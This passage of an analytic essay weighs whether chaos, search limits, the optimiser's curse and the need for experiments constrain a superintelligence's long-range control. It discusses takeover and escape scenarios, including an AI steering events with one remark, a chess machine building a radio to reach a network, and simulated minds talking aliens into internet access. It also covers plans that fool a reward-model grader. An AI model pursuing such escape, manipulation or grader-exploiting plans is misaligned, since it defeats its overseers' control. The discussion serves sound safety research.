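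He also imagines an agent with two options, one that leads to total chaos and one that gives the maximum reward. The agent can perform perfectly by choosing the second, without learning anything about the chaos. This is a sound counterexample to any general rule that chaos implies low skill, but it doesn't show how many real goals offer a similar way to avoid the chaos.

Gwern also appeals to the mathematician John von Neumann, who is often quoted as saying "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the quotation to page 182 of Freeman Dyson's *Infinite in All Directions*. Dyson was recalling a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950 and, according to the site, was describing von Neumann's idea in his own words. The line is therefore evidence of an ambition for weather science, as a listener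 remembered it decades later.

Prediction and control are closely related mathematically. Like Hoffman's team, Sawada and colleagues used forecasting methods to find their interventions. They treated the air pressure they wanted the cyclone to have an hour later as though an instrument had measured it. But someone still has to make the change to the air that these methods identify.

### When long forecasts lose their value

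An agent that can adjust its plans may have little use for a long-range forecast, even if one is available. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), which Gwern cites, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen model a decision-maker who keeps adapting to a changing environment and has to pay for each change of course. They find that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when the long-run future is very uncertain and adjustment is expensive.

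A simple version shows why. Suppose the best action in period $t$ would be $\theta_t$, and the agent actually chooses $x_t$. It wants to keep the total of

$$(x_t - \theta_t)^2 + \alpha\,(x_t - x_{t-1})^2$$

as low as possible over many periods. The first term is the cost of being in the wrong place and the second is the cost of moving, so a large $\alpha$ means that changes of course are expensive. If the agent cares about the future as much as the present, its best policy is to move part of the way towards a weighted average of the current target and all the forecast ones. A forecast for $k$ periods ahead counts $\mu^k$ times as much as the current target, where $\mu$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $\alpha$.

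With $\alpha = 1$, $\mu$ is about 0.38, and a forecast five periods ahead gets less than 1% of the weight of the current target. With $\alpha = 10$, $\mu$ is about 0.73, and a forecast ten periods ahead gets about 4%. The agent can largely ignore the distant future because it can respond later with less effort, when it knows more.

Long forecasts regain their value when changing course is very hard. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, a forecast ten periods ahead gets 73% as much weight as the current target. Changing course is much harder for an engineer who decides where to build a dam than for a farmer who chooses a crop every spring. The AI in the tone-of-voice story is the extreme case, because it can never adjust anything after it has spoken.

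This version assumes that the agent can undo any mistake at some loss, and that the environment doesn't respond to what the agent does. An agent has more reason to look ahead than the formula suggests if it has enemies or could lose everything through one bad step.

### What steering costs

An agent that relies on correction has to stay in contact with whatever it is steering. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but says they would have to adjust their inputs daily to keep up with the growing uncertainty. Each contact also gives someone a chance to notice or cut the connection. If an AI has a 1% chance of losing access each week, it has only about a 7% chance of keeping that access for five years.

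Repeated correction also requires instruments and the power to act. From 1962, the American government's Project STORMFURY tried for about two decades to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. Sawada and colleagues report that the project never established a robust effect on hurricane intensity. Simulations can remove water vapour from any patch of air. Their suggestions for doing this over a real ocean include chemical films that slow evaporation, but nobody knows how well these would work in a storm.

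Delay is a harder problem because the error it causes grows exponentially with its length. Suppose the controller of the doubling map receives its measurements ten steps late. It can account for the pushes it made during the delay, but old measurement errors and new disturbances keep doubling, so it can keep the state only within about 0.4% of the range instead of three millionths. With a delay of 17 steps, the possible error covers the whole range, and the controller can no longer steer the state.

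*History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that move as fast as, or faster than, an experimenter can measure them, calculate a nudge and apply it. The paper's solution is to calculate the nudge one or more cycles in advance. This works when the system is predictable for at least that long, so a slow controller has to predict further ahead than a fast one.

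Opponents also disturb the system. Acting at random protects them well against a plan made in advance, but less well against an agent that can react. Even if a prison assigns its guards by lot, a planner who sees the rota in the morning can adapt to it the same day. Gwern mentions a robot from the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan that uses a high-speed camera to play rock-paper-scissors. It can beat a person who chooses at random without having to predict the choice, because it sees which shape the person's hand is forming and responds in time.

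A player can defend against this robot by denying it information or time, for instance by having both players write down their choices in secret. Human institutions can similarly keep decisions confidential until they take effect. Opponents who watch and respond are harder to counter than ones who act at random, because they can target whatever the controller is trying to achieve. A controller can't cancel a push stronger than its own, however quickly it sees the push coming. So feedback makes it plausible that an agent could steer a system where it has access, speed and force, but whether it could prevail against people who oppose it depends on whether it has more of these than they do.

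### Making the world more predictable

An agent can also change a system so that it needs less steering. AI Impacts notes that traffic may become chaotic at some rates of flow, and that city planners try to keep it moving smoothly. If planners can design roads on which chaotic jams seldom form, they don't have to predict what each car would do in one. At the start of their paper, Ott and colleagues also mention altering a whole system, but they describe this as possibly costly and look for a cheaper method instead.

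Gwern applies the argument to hurricanes. Someone who wants to limit the damage could try to disrupt a storm as it forms or steer it later. If neither would work, they could change tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. The storms would be just as unpredictable, but they would do much less damage when they hit those coasts.

This weakens the argument that chaos severely limits what a superintelligence could do, because an agent that can rebuild its surroundings may be able to remove the steps that depend on predicting a chaotic system.

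But rebuilding is slow and conspicuous. A change in the tax rules has to get through a legislature, where many people will try to amend or repeal it, and new roads take years and a lot of money. An AI that meant to make the world more predictable would first have to acquire the power to change it, while the world was still unpredictable and people could still object. In the tone-of-voice story, the AI needs no such power, because one remark is enough and nobody notices it.

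## The reply from the size of the search space

Defenders of long-range control also argue from the size of the search space, which is the set of all actions or plans an optimiser can choose from. This argument doesn't depend on steering. Even a single remark can take a huge number of forms, and a written plan can take far more, so they conclude that some remark or plan must lead to the chosen result. The argument has four premises.

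1. The search space is enormous.
2. Some plan in it reaches the goal.
3. A superintelligence can find that plan.
4. It can recognise the plan as the right one before acting on it.

The conclusion needs all four. Discussions of a strong optimiser assume the last two, but these two account for most of the difficulty for a physical machine.

### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. He calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for people to survey and if what they know about it doesn't let them easily show that some goal is out of reach. The domains he considers range from tic-tac-toe and chess as pure games, through tic-tac-toe against a real person, to the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole.

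The rules of chess define a set of legal moves, but Yudkowsky points out that a player in a real game could also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces when nobody is looking, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In his most elaborate example, a chess-playing machine forces badly designed circuits to act as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network, and builds a smarter agent that remakes the universe to look as if the machine had won.

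The radio example has some basis in fact. An evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a clock circuit once arranged its transistors into a radio receiver, which picked up a signal from nearby equipment. But the algorithm tested its candidates on physical hardware, so it could select circuits by how they actually behaved and didn't have to predict anything.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't survey the options it is considering. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital (a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI), gives Deep Blue as the classic case, because anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well as it did. An agent can also surprise people without being smarter than they are, if it searches a part of the space that they handle badly.

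A strongly uncontainable agent uses facts that people don't have, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might understand a plan to run river water through it, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

Gwern applied the same thinking to Heninger's pinball machine. Someone who had to get a high score could pay a professional to play, steer a magnetic ball from outside, or push something through the coin slot to block some of the ball's paths. They could open the back with a credit card and switch on the operator's mode, hotwire the machine, or fit new chips. They could also glue false numbers over the display, swap the machine for a fake, or doctor a photograph of the score. Gwern counts nine such hacks, all thought up on the spot, and says chaos theory can't rule out any of them.

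Having several methods can make success likely even if each one is unreliable. If each of the nine hacks had an independent 30% chance of working and failures did no harm, at least one would work about 96% of the time. But all nine work at close range and within a short time, and three of them only change what people believe about the score. None would help someone make the ball hit a particular disc on its twentieth bounce.

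### Does a large space contain a plan that works?

Nobody disputes that the space is large. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, the number of possible texts 1,000 characters long is

$$30^{1000} \approx 10^{1477}$$

This overstates the number of different things an agent could bring about, because most of these texts are gibberish and many of the others would have the same effect on a reader.

The size of a search space doesn't establish that any option in it works. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, and none of them is odd. In the discussion of Heninger's pinball essay, one participant argued that imprecise measurements limit how useful intelligence can be. Gwern answered that in the board game Go, any such limit turned out to be far beyond anything that mattered, and that nobody knows where the limits are elsewhere. This is a fair reply to the claim that the limits are low,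 but it doesn't show that they are high. The participant responded that even an infinitely intelligent Go player who can only make legal moves will lose to an average player who starts with enough extra stones.

The claim that some plan works is also ambiguous. Let $\omega$ stand for everything about the world that the planner can't predict. In a chaotic world with $10^{1477}$ possible texts, there may well be some text for every $\omega$ that leads to the chosen result. But a planner who doesn't know $\omega$ needs a single text that leads to the result for most values of $\omega$, which is a much stronger requirement. Similarly, every lottery draw has a winning ticket, but no single ticket wins most draws, however many tickets there are.

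### Finding the plan

Physics rules out trying every option. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Even if checking a text took only one operation, that would be enough to check every text of up to only 81 characters. On Lloyd's deliberately high estimate, all the computers people had built by the early 2000s could have checked every text of up to about 21 characters. A quantum computer can search $N$ options in roughly $\sqrt{N}$ steps, which would raise the universe's limit to about 162 characters.

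People write good texts of 1,000 characters every day without trying all the others, because the search space has structure. A burglar can open a lock with 1,000 dials, each with 30 settings, in at most 30,000 tries if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. If the lock does nothing until every dial is right, the burglar may have to try all $10^{1477}$ combinations.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* builds this distinction into its definition of a rich problem, which is one where extra computing power would improve on the current best solution. A problem is not rich if it has a single good solution that no feasible computation can reach and all the other options are equally bad. An advanced agent might do no better on such a problem than a person. Whether a problem is rich is a different question from whether people can survey the domain or prove limits on it. For example,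 people cannot survey all possible 1,000-character passwords, but more computing power would not bring anyone noticeably closer to the right one.

The tone-of-voice plan looks more like the password than the clicking lock. If whether a remark succeeds depends on chaos, changing one word will lead to an unrelated future, so a near miss doesn't help locate the right remark. Building a better battery is more like the clicking lock, because a design that resembles a good one is often fairly good too.

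Researchers can measure how much extra search helps in chess, which has a great deal of structure. For *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn had the chess program Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves. He then had it choose the next move while examining a limited number of positions, and doubled the limit at each level. He judged its choices against the three best moves from a search of $2^{34}$ positions, or about 17 billion, which took about four hours.

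More search helped Stockfish a lot at first, but it was just as likely to pick one of the best moves after examining $2^{23}$ positions as after $2^{30}$, 128 times as many. Beyond about $2^{19}$ positions, each doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

Guinn takes this as evidence of diminishing returns, but he concedes that small gains can matter. He says a player who makes a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. He also expects machines to replace many workers by being slightly better, and gives the example of an accountant who finds 3% more in tax savings. This concession is important for the contest claim, because it would be little comfort to someone in conflict with a superintelligence that it was only a few per cent better at each decision.

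The experiment also has two weaknesses. It counted how often Stockfish changed its choice of move, but not how much better the new move was. It also judged moves by a deeper search with the same program, so it couldn't detect good moves that Stockfish undervalues at every depth. Guinn mentions that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second, but its neural network was better at choosing which ones to examine.

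Guinn replies that neural networks also stop improving after enough training. That is often true of a particular network, but people can then design a better one. The flattening curve shows that a planner gains less and less by searching longer in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence about how much a better search method would help.

### Recognising the plan before acting

Finding a good plan is of little use to a planner who can't tell it from the bad ones. The same problem arises with language models, which can generate many answers to a question but usually have to submit one. The chance that at least one answer is right, called coverage, grows steadily with the number of attempts. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the success rate of the chosen answers can stall far below coverage, because real checking methods accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

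*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that only a few fields have a dependable way to check an answer, such as running a proof through a proof assistant. An example in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why more attempts can't replace such a check. Suppose that all but one of $M$ actions are safe, and that a generator proposes every action equally often, whichever one is unsafe. Someone who sees only the proposals can't learn which action to avoid, however many they collect. They need information from another source, such as a test.

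A library of every possible text would contain instructions for building an air conditioner, but an eleventh-century reader who found them would have no reason to prefer them to millions of other pages. Yudkowsky uses the example of the air conditioner to show that people might not recognise a superintelligence's plan. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would not recognise a plan that works through causes it doesn't know about.

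The planner also cannot test each plan on a perfect copy of the world. Lloyd notes that his figures are also the minimum needed to simulate the whole universe accurately on a quantum computer, so no machine inside the universe could do that even once. A planner has to use a simplified model, so its estimates will contain errors.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to select one that has been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for business decisions. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about their work, gives an example in which every option is worth nothing and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options will seem to be worth about 0.85, and the best-looking of thirty about 2.

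Plans that really do differ in value are only slightly more complicated. Suppose that their true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and that the planner's estimates add an independent normal error with standard deviation $e$. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the best-looking of $N$ plans has an expected estimate of

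$$\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\; m_N$$

On average, only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of a plan's estimate reflects its true value, and the rest is error. Multiplying the two gives the true gain from choosing the best-looking plan:

$$G = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\; m_N$$

For a million plans, $m_N$ is about 4.9. The table shows what happens as the errors grow, with gains measured in units of $s$.

| Size of error ($e/s$) | Gain the planner expects from the raw estimate | True gain | Plans needed for a true gain of 4.9 |
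|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | $10^6$ |
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | about $10^{11}$ |
| 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 | about $10^{53}$ |
| 10 | 48.9 | 0.5 | about $10^{520}$ |

When the errors are ten times as large as the real differences between plans, the planner expects a gain of nearly 49 but gets about 0.5. It would have to consider about $10^{520}$ plans to make up the loss. Even if it considered $10^{120}$ plans, one for every operation in Lloyd's estimate, the true gain would be only about 2.3.

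Better predictions help much more. Halving the error, from ten times the real spread to five, nearly doubles the gain. To get the same increase by searching alone, the planner would have to search about $10^{21}$ plans instead of a million. If the goal lies beyond the forecast horizon, so that the estimates have no correlation with the true values, the gain is zero however many plans there are.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain and using Bayes' rule to combine it with prior knowledge before choosing. A commenter on the LessWrong post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents and the estimate's uncertainty. The first box is labelled 50, with no uncertainty. The other nine labels are very uncertain, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so someone who allows for the uncertainty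 takes the first box and gets five more coins than someone who picks the highest label.

Other readers disagreed about how serious this problem would be for a superintelligence. One hoped it would be less serious than for a human. Another expected it to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it. The mathematics partly supports both views. A superintelligence that knew how large its errors were would expect a gain of 0.5 instead of 49, so it would not be disappointed. But if all its estimates are equally uncertain, correcting them shrinks them all in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so it still chooses the same plan and gets the same small gain.

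### When large errors are common

Under these assumptions, considering more plans never does harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the same model of value plus noise to study reward models, which are programs that learn to score a language model's answers roughly as people would. If this noise were the only problem, real quality would always rise with the score. In the experiments, real quality eventually fell as the score kept rising, so some of the assumptions must have been wrong.

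The errors may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than true value does, the expected true value of what an agent selects falls back to the average for all the options as the agent insists on higher and higher estimates. This happens because an extremely high estimate is almost certainly due to an extreme error. If the errors instead have very light tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

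The same reasoning can favour the defender. If the plans' true values have heavier tails than the errors in estimating them, so that a few plans are vastly better than the rest, a plan with an extraordinarily high estimate is probably extraordinarily good.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when true value has an upper limit, as a probability of success does. In their setup, a language model produces $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the selected answer approaches the best possible one as $N$ grows. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, the quality of the selected answer levels off. With still heavier tails, the quality rises at first and then falls back to the average. If the errors are largest for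 the worst answers, even normal errors can make the selected answer worse than one chosen at random.

Real reward models seem to behave better than the worst of these cases. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found scores consistent with light tails, though they thought the errors were probably not independent of true quality. Gui and colleagues found few failures in public data on several tasks, all of them in code generation. In a separate test, they gave a reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy was highest when the model chose among four answers and about six percentage points lower when it chose among 256.

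These searches are tiny compared with those in the argument from size, and success in a small search does not guarantee success in a larger one. Gui and colleagues warn that a heavy tail can stay hidden until $N$ is large enough to reach it, so nobody should extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

Nobody has measured the errors a planner would make about events years ahead. Their distribution may have heavy tails, because an error that grows by a different random factor at each step tends towards a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, at least until the error reaches the size of the system.

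### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the picture of an agent that rates every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest rating. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he considers designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another grades them. If the proposing part searches all possible plans for the highest grade, it will look for plans that fool the grader. An agent meant to make diamonds might choose the plan whose description most misleads the grader about how many diamonds it would produce.

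Turner thinks a sensible agent wouldn't plan like this. He says that if he searched all possible plans for the one he would rate highest, he would have to consider the most dangerous ideas his mind could encounter and make sure he rated none of them too highly. A commenter on the post adds that an agent who understood the optimiser's curse would expect such a search to end in an arbitrary plan of little value, and would reject the method as harmful to its own interests.

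One critic worried that an agent that doesn't maximise would lose a fair fight, such as an economic competition, to one that does. Turner answered that this was backwards, because the maximiser wastes effort searching for misleading plans and then defending itself against them. Another critic accepted that realistic agents might generate only two or three plans and choose among them, but didn't think this made them safe. The plans would presumably not be random, so one would have to ask how the agent came up with them.

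Turner's objection goes beyond the simple version of the curse. If errors were independent and normally distributed, a sensible agent would consider as many plans as it could. His objection requires the errors to be worse among the highest-rated plans, which is very plausible in a space that contains every possible misleading description.

If he is right, the number of possible plans explains little about what a superintelligence could do. Its power would come from the knowledge that lets it think of a few good plans, much as AlphaZero's came from knowing which positions to examine. A defender can still say that a superintelligence would have far more of this knowledge than people do, but that argument depends on what the superintelligence knows, and the $10^{1477}$ texts add little to it.

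### Plans that avoid what nobody can predict

A careful defender can drop the claim that one of so many plans must happen to work, and look for a different kind of plan. A robust plan succeeds across most of the ways the unpredictable parts of the world could turn out. The planner no longer has to know which future will occur. It looks for the plan $a$ with the highest value of

$$R(a) = P_\omega(a \text{ succeeds})$$

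where the probability covers all the possible values of $\omega$. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made this point about an AI that only answers questions. Its owners wouldn't ask it to predict unpredictable things, he wrote, but to produce plans, and it would come up with plans that don't rely on such predictions.

The optimiser's curse affects robust plans much less. A planner can estimate their value more accurately, because their success doesn't depend on details it can't know. Robust plans are like the box marked 50. A planner that corrects for its own uncertainty will therefore tend to prefer them without anyone telling it to.

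A planner can also fairly easily rule out plans that succeed only by luck. Suppose it tests a million plans in 20 simulated futures each, and every plan has a 50% chance of success in each future. About one plan will succeed in all 20 by chance. With 40 futures per plan, the chance that any plan succeeds every time is about one in a million. Each extra future halves, on average, the number of plans that succeed every time by luck, so the number of futures needed per plan grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans.

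Running more simulations doesn't help if the model is wrong, and a search over many plans may favour those that look good only because of the model's mistakes. The planner can partly guard against this by testing its plans in several models, but only if the models don't all share the same mistakes.

Opponents also make planning harder. A chess plan that works against most replies can still lose to the best one, and a good opponent will look for it. A plan opposed by people who watch and respond has to survive their best efforts, and there may be far fewer such plans than plans that survive bad luck.

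Even so, this version of the argument is serious. Most of what people achieve over long periods depends on robust plans, and a superintelligence might find many that people have missed. Critics of long-range control reply, however, that relying on robust plans means giving up the kind of control in dispute. The plan in the tone-of-voice story works only by a fluke, so a search for robust plans would discard it.

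The rejoinder needs one qualification, because robust plans can have quite exact results. Someone who posts a letter can be fairly sure it will reach a particular house on another continent without knowing which vans or aircraft will carry it. This works because postal workers read the address at each stage and correct mistakes, much as a copy of the AI outside its box could correct its own. But a robust plan can't direct a chain of unpredictable events to a chosen result if nothing corrects errors along the way. So the argument from robust plans supports the steering claim, and perhaps the contest claim, but not the one-act claim.

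### Is "nobody can rule it out" evidence that a plan exists?

In a rich domain, as Yudkowsky first defines it, people can't easily prove that a goal is out of reach. How strongly this suggests that the goal can be reached depends on how often people manage to prove that impossible goals are impossible.

Suppose that if no working plan existed, people would have found a sound proof of this with probability $b$. If a working plan does exist, no such proof is possible. The absence of a proof therefore multiplies the odds that a plan exists by

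$$\frac{1}{1-b}$$

In tic-tac-toe, $b$ is very close to 1 because anyone can work through the whole game. If nobody could prove that a certain result was impossible there, it would very probably be possible. In human affairs, people can hardly ever prove that something is impossible, even when it is. If $b$ is 1%, the absence of a proof raises the odds that a plan exists by only about 1%. The absence of a proof is therefore almost no evidence that a plan exists in the domains where impossibility is hardest to prove.

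History is better evidence, but it supports a more general conclusion. Arbital discusses what would have happened if people in the tenth century had tried to put an upper limit on twentieth-century technology. They would surely have set it much too low, but they also couldn't have ruled out an elixir of immortality, which nobody has found. The record is a good reason to expect that a superintelligence would do things people haven't thought of, but it is weak evidence that it could do any particular thing someone has imagined.

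Yudkowsky mostly uses these ideas to advise people who want to make a powerful AI safe. He tells them to assume that it might find any loophole in their reasoning, and to flag every point where they rely on its options being limited. He suggests treating nearly every superintelligence as having at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. That figure refers to the chance that people couldn't survey the machine's options, not the chance that any of those options would achieve a given goal.

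The advice makes sense as a rule for designers, because a needless precaution usually does far less harm than a missed loophole. But the rule can't replace an estimate of how likely an AI is to control a particular distant event. That estimate requires evidence about the event, such as how far ahead anyone can predict the steps that lead to it and whether the AI could correct its course on the way.

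## Whether reasoning can replace observation and experiment

Even a planner that searches as well as physics allows can lack a fact that its plan depends on. Critics of long-range control expect this to happen often. Defenders reply that a superintelligence would infer far more than people do from the same facts.

Reasoning alone can resolve some uncertainty. The definition of pi determines its billionth digit, so the digit can be calculated without an experiment. But to learn which way up a coin lies under a cup, someone has to look. Many practical questions fall in between, because the answer is already in data that people have collected but not understood.

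Bayes' rule shows what a better reasoner can contribute. If $A$ and $B$ are rival theories and $D$ is the data so far, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

A better reasoner might think of $A$ when nobody else has, notice that $A$ is simpler than $B$, or calculate more accurately how probable $A$ makes the data. But if both theories make the data equally probable, the last factor is 1 and the data don't change the odds. To distinguish the theories, someone has to observe something that $A$ and $B$ predict differently.

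### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about how much a good reasoner could learn from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of 256, one star per second as seen from Earth. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 binary digits. They work out that the digits form a grid, and some suspect that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. Another grid arrives every ten years, and by the fifth the physicists know roughly what to expect.

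The senders turn out to be aliens who are not very intelligent and are apparently running the human universe as a simulation. The humans think vastly faster than the aliens do. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, get someone to mix mailed proteins, and are building nanomachines within three alien days.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, and updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

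He accepts that no one can expect a single bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He thinks these limits are far above anything the humans in the story achieve. This is plausible on a raw count of bits, since one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, more than the whole first message from the stars. But the correlation limit can be much tighter, because perhaps none of those bits depend on the fact the observer is trying to learn.

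The story itself includes a question that reasoning alone failed to settle. After the first grid, two theories survived: the five-dimensional one, and one that treated the grid as a cellular automaton, a pattern that updates itself by simple rules. A planet full of brilliant people couldn't choose between them in ten years. When the stars flickered again, 128 bits, or about two minutes of new data, were enough to discredit the leading automaton theories.

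### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The essay grants that an AI could learn a lot from the first few frames. It could notice that a red patch changes the way a rotating solid object would, conclude that space has three dimensions, and find that the apple accelerates steadily. Further frames soon stop helping, because the twenty-first shows the same steady acceleration as the twenty before it.

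Many theories predict steady acceleration. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against it, because they don't visibly attract each other.

Two apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. If they each weigh 100 grams and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. In ten seconds, gravity would move each apple by little more than a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument. To measure this kind of force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish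 needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

The webcam also can't show that gravity weakens with the square of distance. An apple gets closer to the Earth's centre as it falls, so the pull on it grows slightly. After a fall of $x$ metres, with $R$ as the Earth's radius, this has added a distance of about

$$\frac{x^2}{3R}$$

For a fall of one metre, the effect is about 50 billionths of a metre, or a twenty-thousandth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. Relativity changes the rate of fall by only about one part in a billion, which an observer estimating that rate from the same frames would never notice.

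The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Neither effect is visible in a video of an apple. titotal also says that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics from software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that confidently deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the rules that produced them.

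titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would rank Newtonian gravity near the top of its list and give relativity a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, since he says only that relativity would be under consideration and perhaps not the leading hypothesis. A powerful enough reasoner might indeed write down Einstein's equations among many others. But a planner needs more than a list that contains the truth. If a thousand theories remain plausible and a device would work under only one of them, the planner doesn't yet know whether to build it.

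Any real AI would have far more data than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. It could read every physics textbook, so it wouldn't have to rediscover relativity. The facts it would most likely lack are ones that nobody has written down, such as how an untested protein folds or what a new drug does to a liver.

### Thinking time and calendar time

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. *That Alien Message* ends in much the same way.

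Kelly objects that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and clever scientists can't hurry a cell's metabolism. He expects AI to speed up science, but not to deliver instant results.

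Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, starts from a similar observation and reaches a much more dramatic forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks what limits the returns to intelligence, much as a shortage of planes limits what an air force gains from more pilots. He lists five factors: the outside world moves at its own speed, some data don't exist, some systems are too complex or chaotic to untangle, people impose constraints through laws and habits, and the laws of physics are absolute. He expects most of these limits to loosen over time, as an AI invents better experiments or builds instruments to collect the missing data.

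A simple formula shows how waiting limits a fast thinker. Suppose a project needs $n$ rounds of experiment, one after another. Each round takes a time $w$ in the laboratory and a time $h$ of human thought, and the AI thinks $s$ times as fast as people do. The project then takes

$$T = n\left(w + \frac{h}{s}\right)$$

A research project with 20 rounds, each requiring a month of laboratory work and two months of thought, would take people five years. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need about 20 months for the laboratory work. To finish in six months, it would have to use only six rounds or cut each round to about nine days.

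Amodei guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could manage 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to "go right the first time". He thinks researchers must repeat some experiments and designs a minimum number of times to learn things that nobody could deduce.

### Doing more with fewer experiments

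Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accept that a fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that intelligence can reduce the waiting, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Most of their suggestions reduce $n$ or $w$ in the formula.

The first is to get more from old data. Their main example is Einstein, whose theory explained Mercury's orbit before anyone tested it on new data at the solar eclipse of 1919. They say this test took eight years, so they must be counting from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight. His prediction was half the right value, and by 1915 he had corrected it through more work on the theory, without eclipse data. This makes the episode even better evidence for their view than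 they claim. Still, Einstein could do without new data largely because other people had already gathered the data he needed, through generations of planetary observations and many experiments on light, electricity and magnetism.

Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did much of what the scenario Kelly quotes calls cracking protein folding. It learned from existing data, including well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century.

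Another suggestion is to run many tests at once. Suppose that one of 1,024 candidate compounds works and that a test can show whether any given group of them contains it. Halving the candidates with each test finds it in ten rounds. But a planner can find it in a single round by numbering the compounds in binary and running ten tests together, one for each digit, with each test containing the compounds that have a 1 in that position. This works because no test depends on the result of another, so it doesn't help when a planner needs one result before designing the next experiment.

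Simulation can replace some experiments too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have learned to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Engineers know the mechanics of a robot arm well, so simulating one mostly means computing the consequences of known facts. But nobody knows all the relevant facts about a cell. Kelly argues that someone would have to test a simulated cell against real ones, and that these tests could go only as fast as the real cells do.

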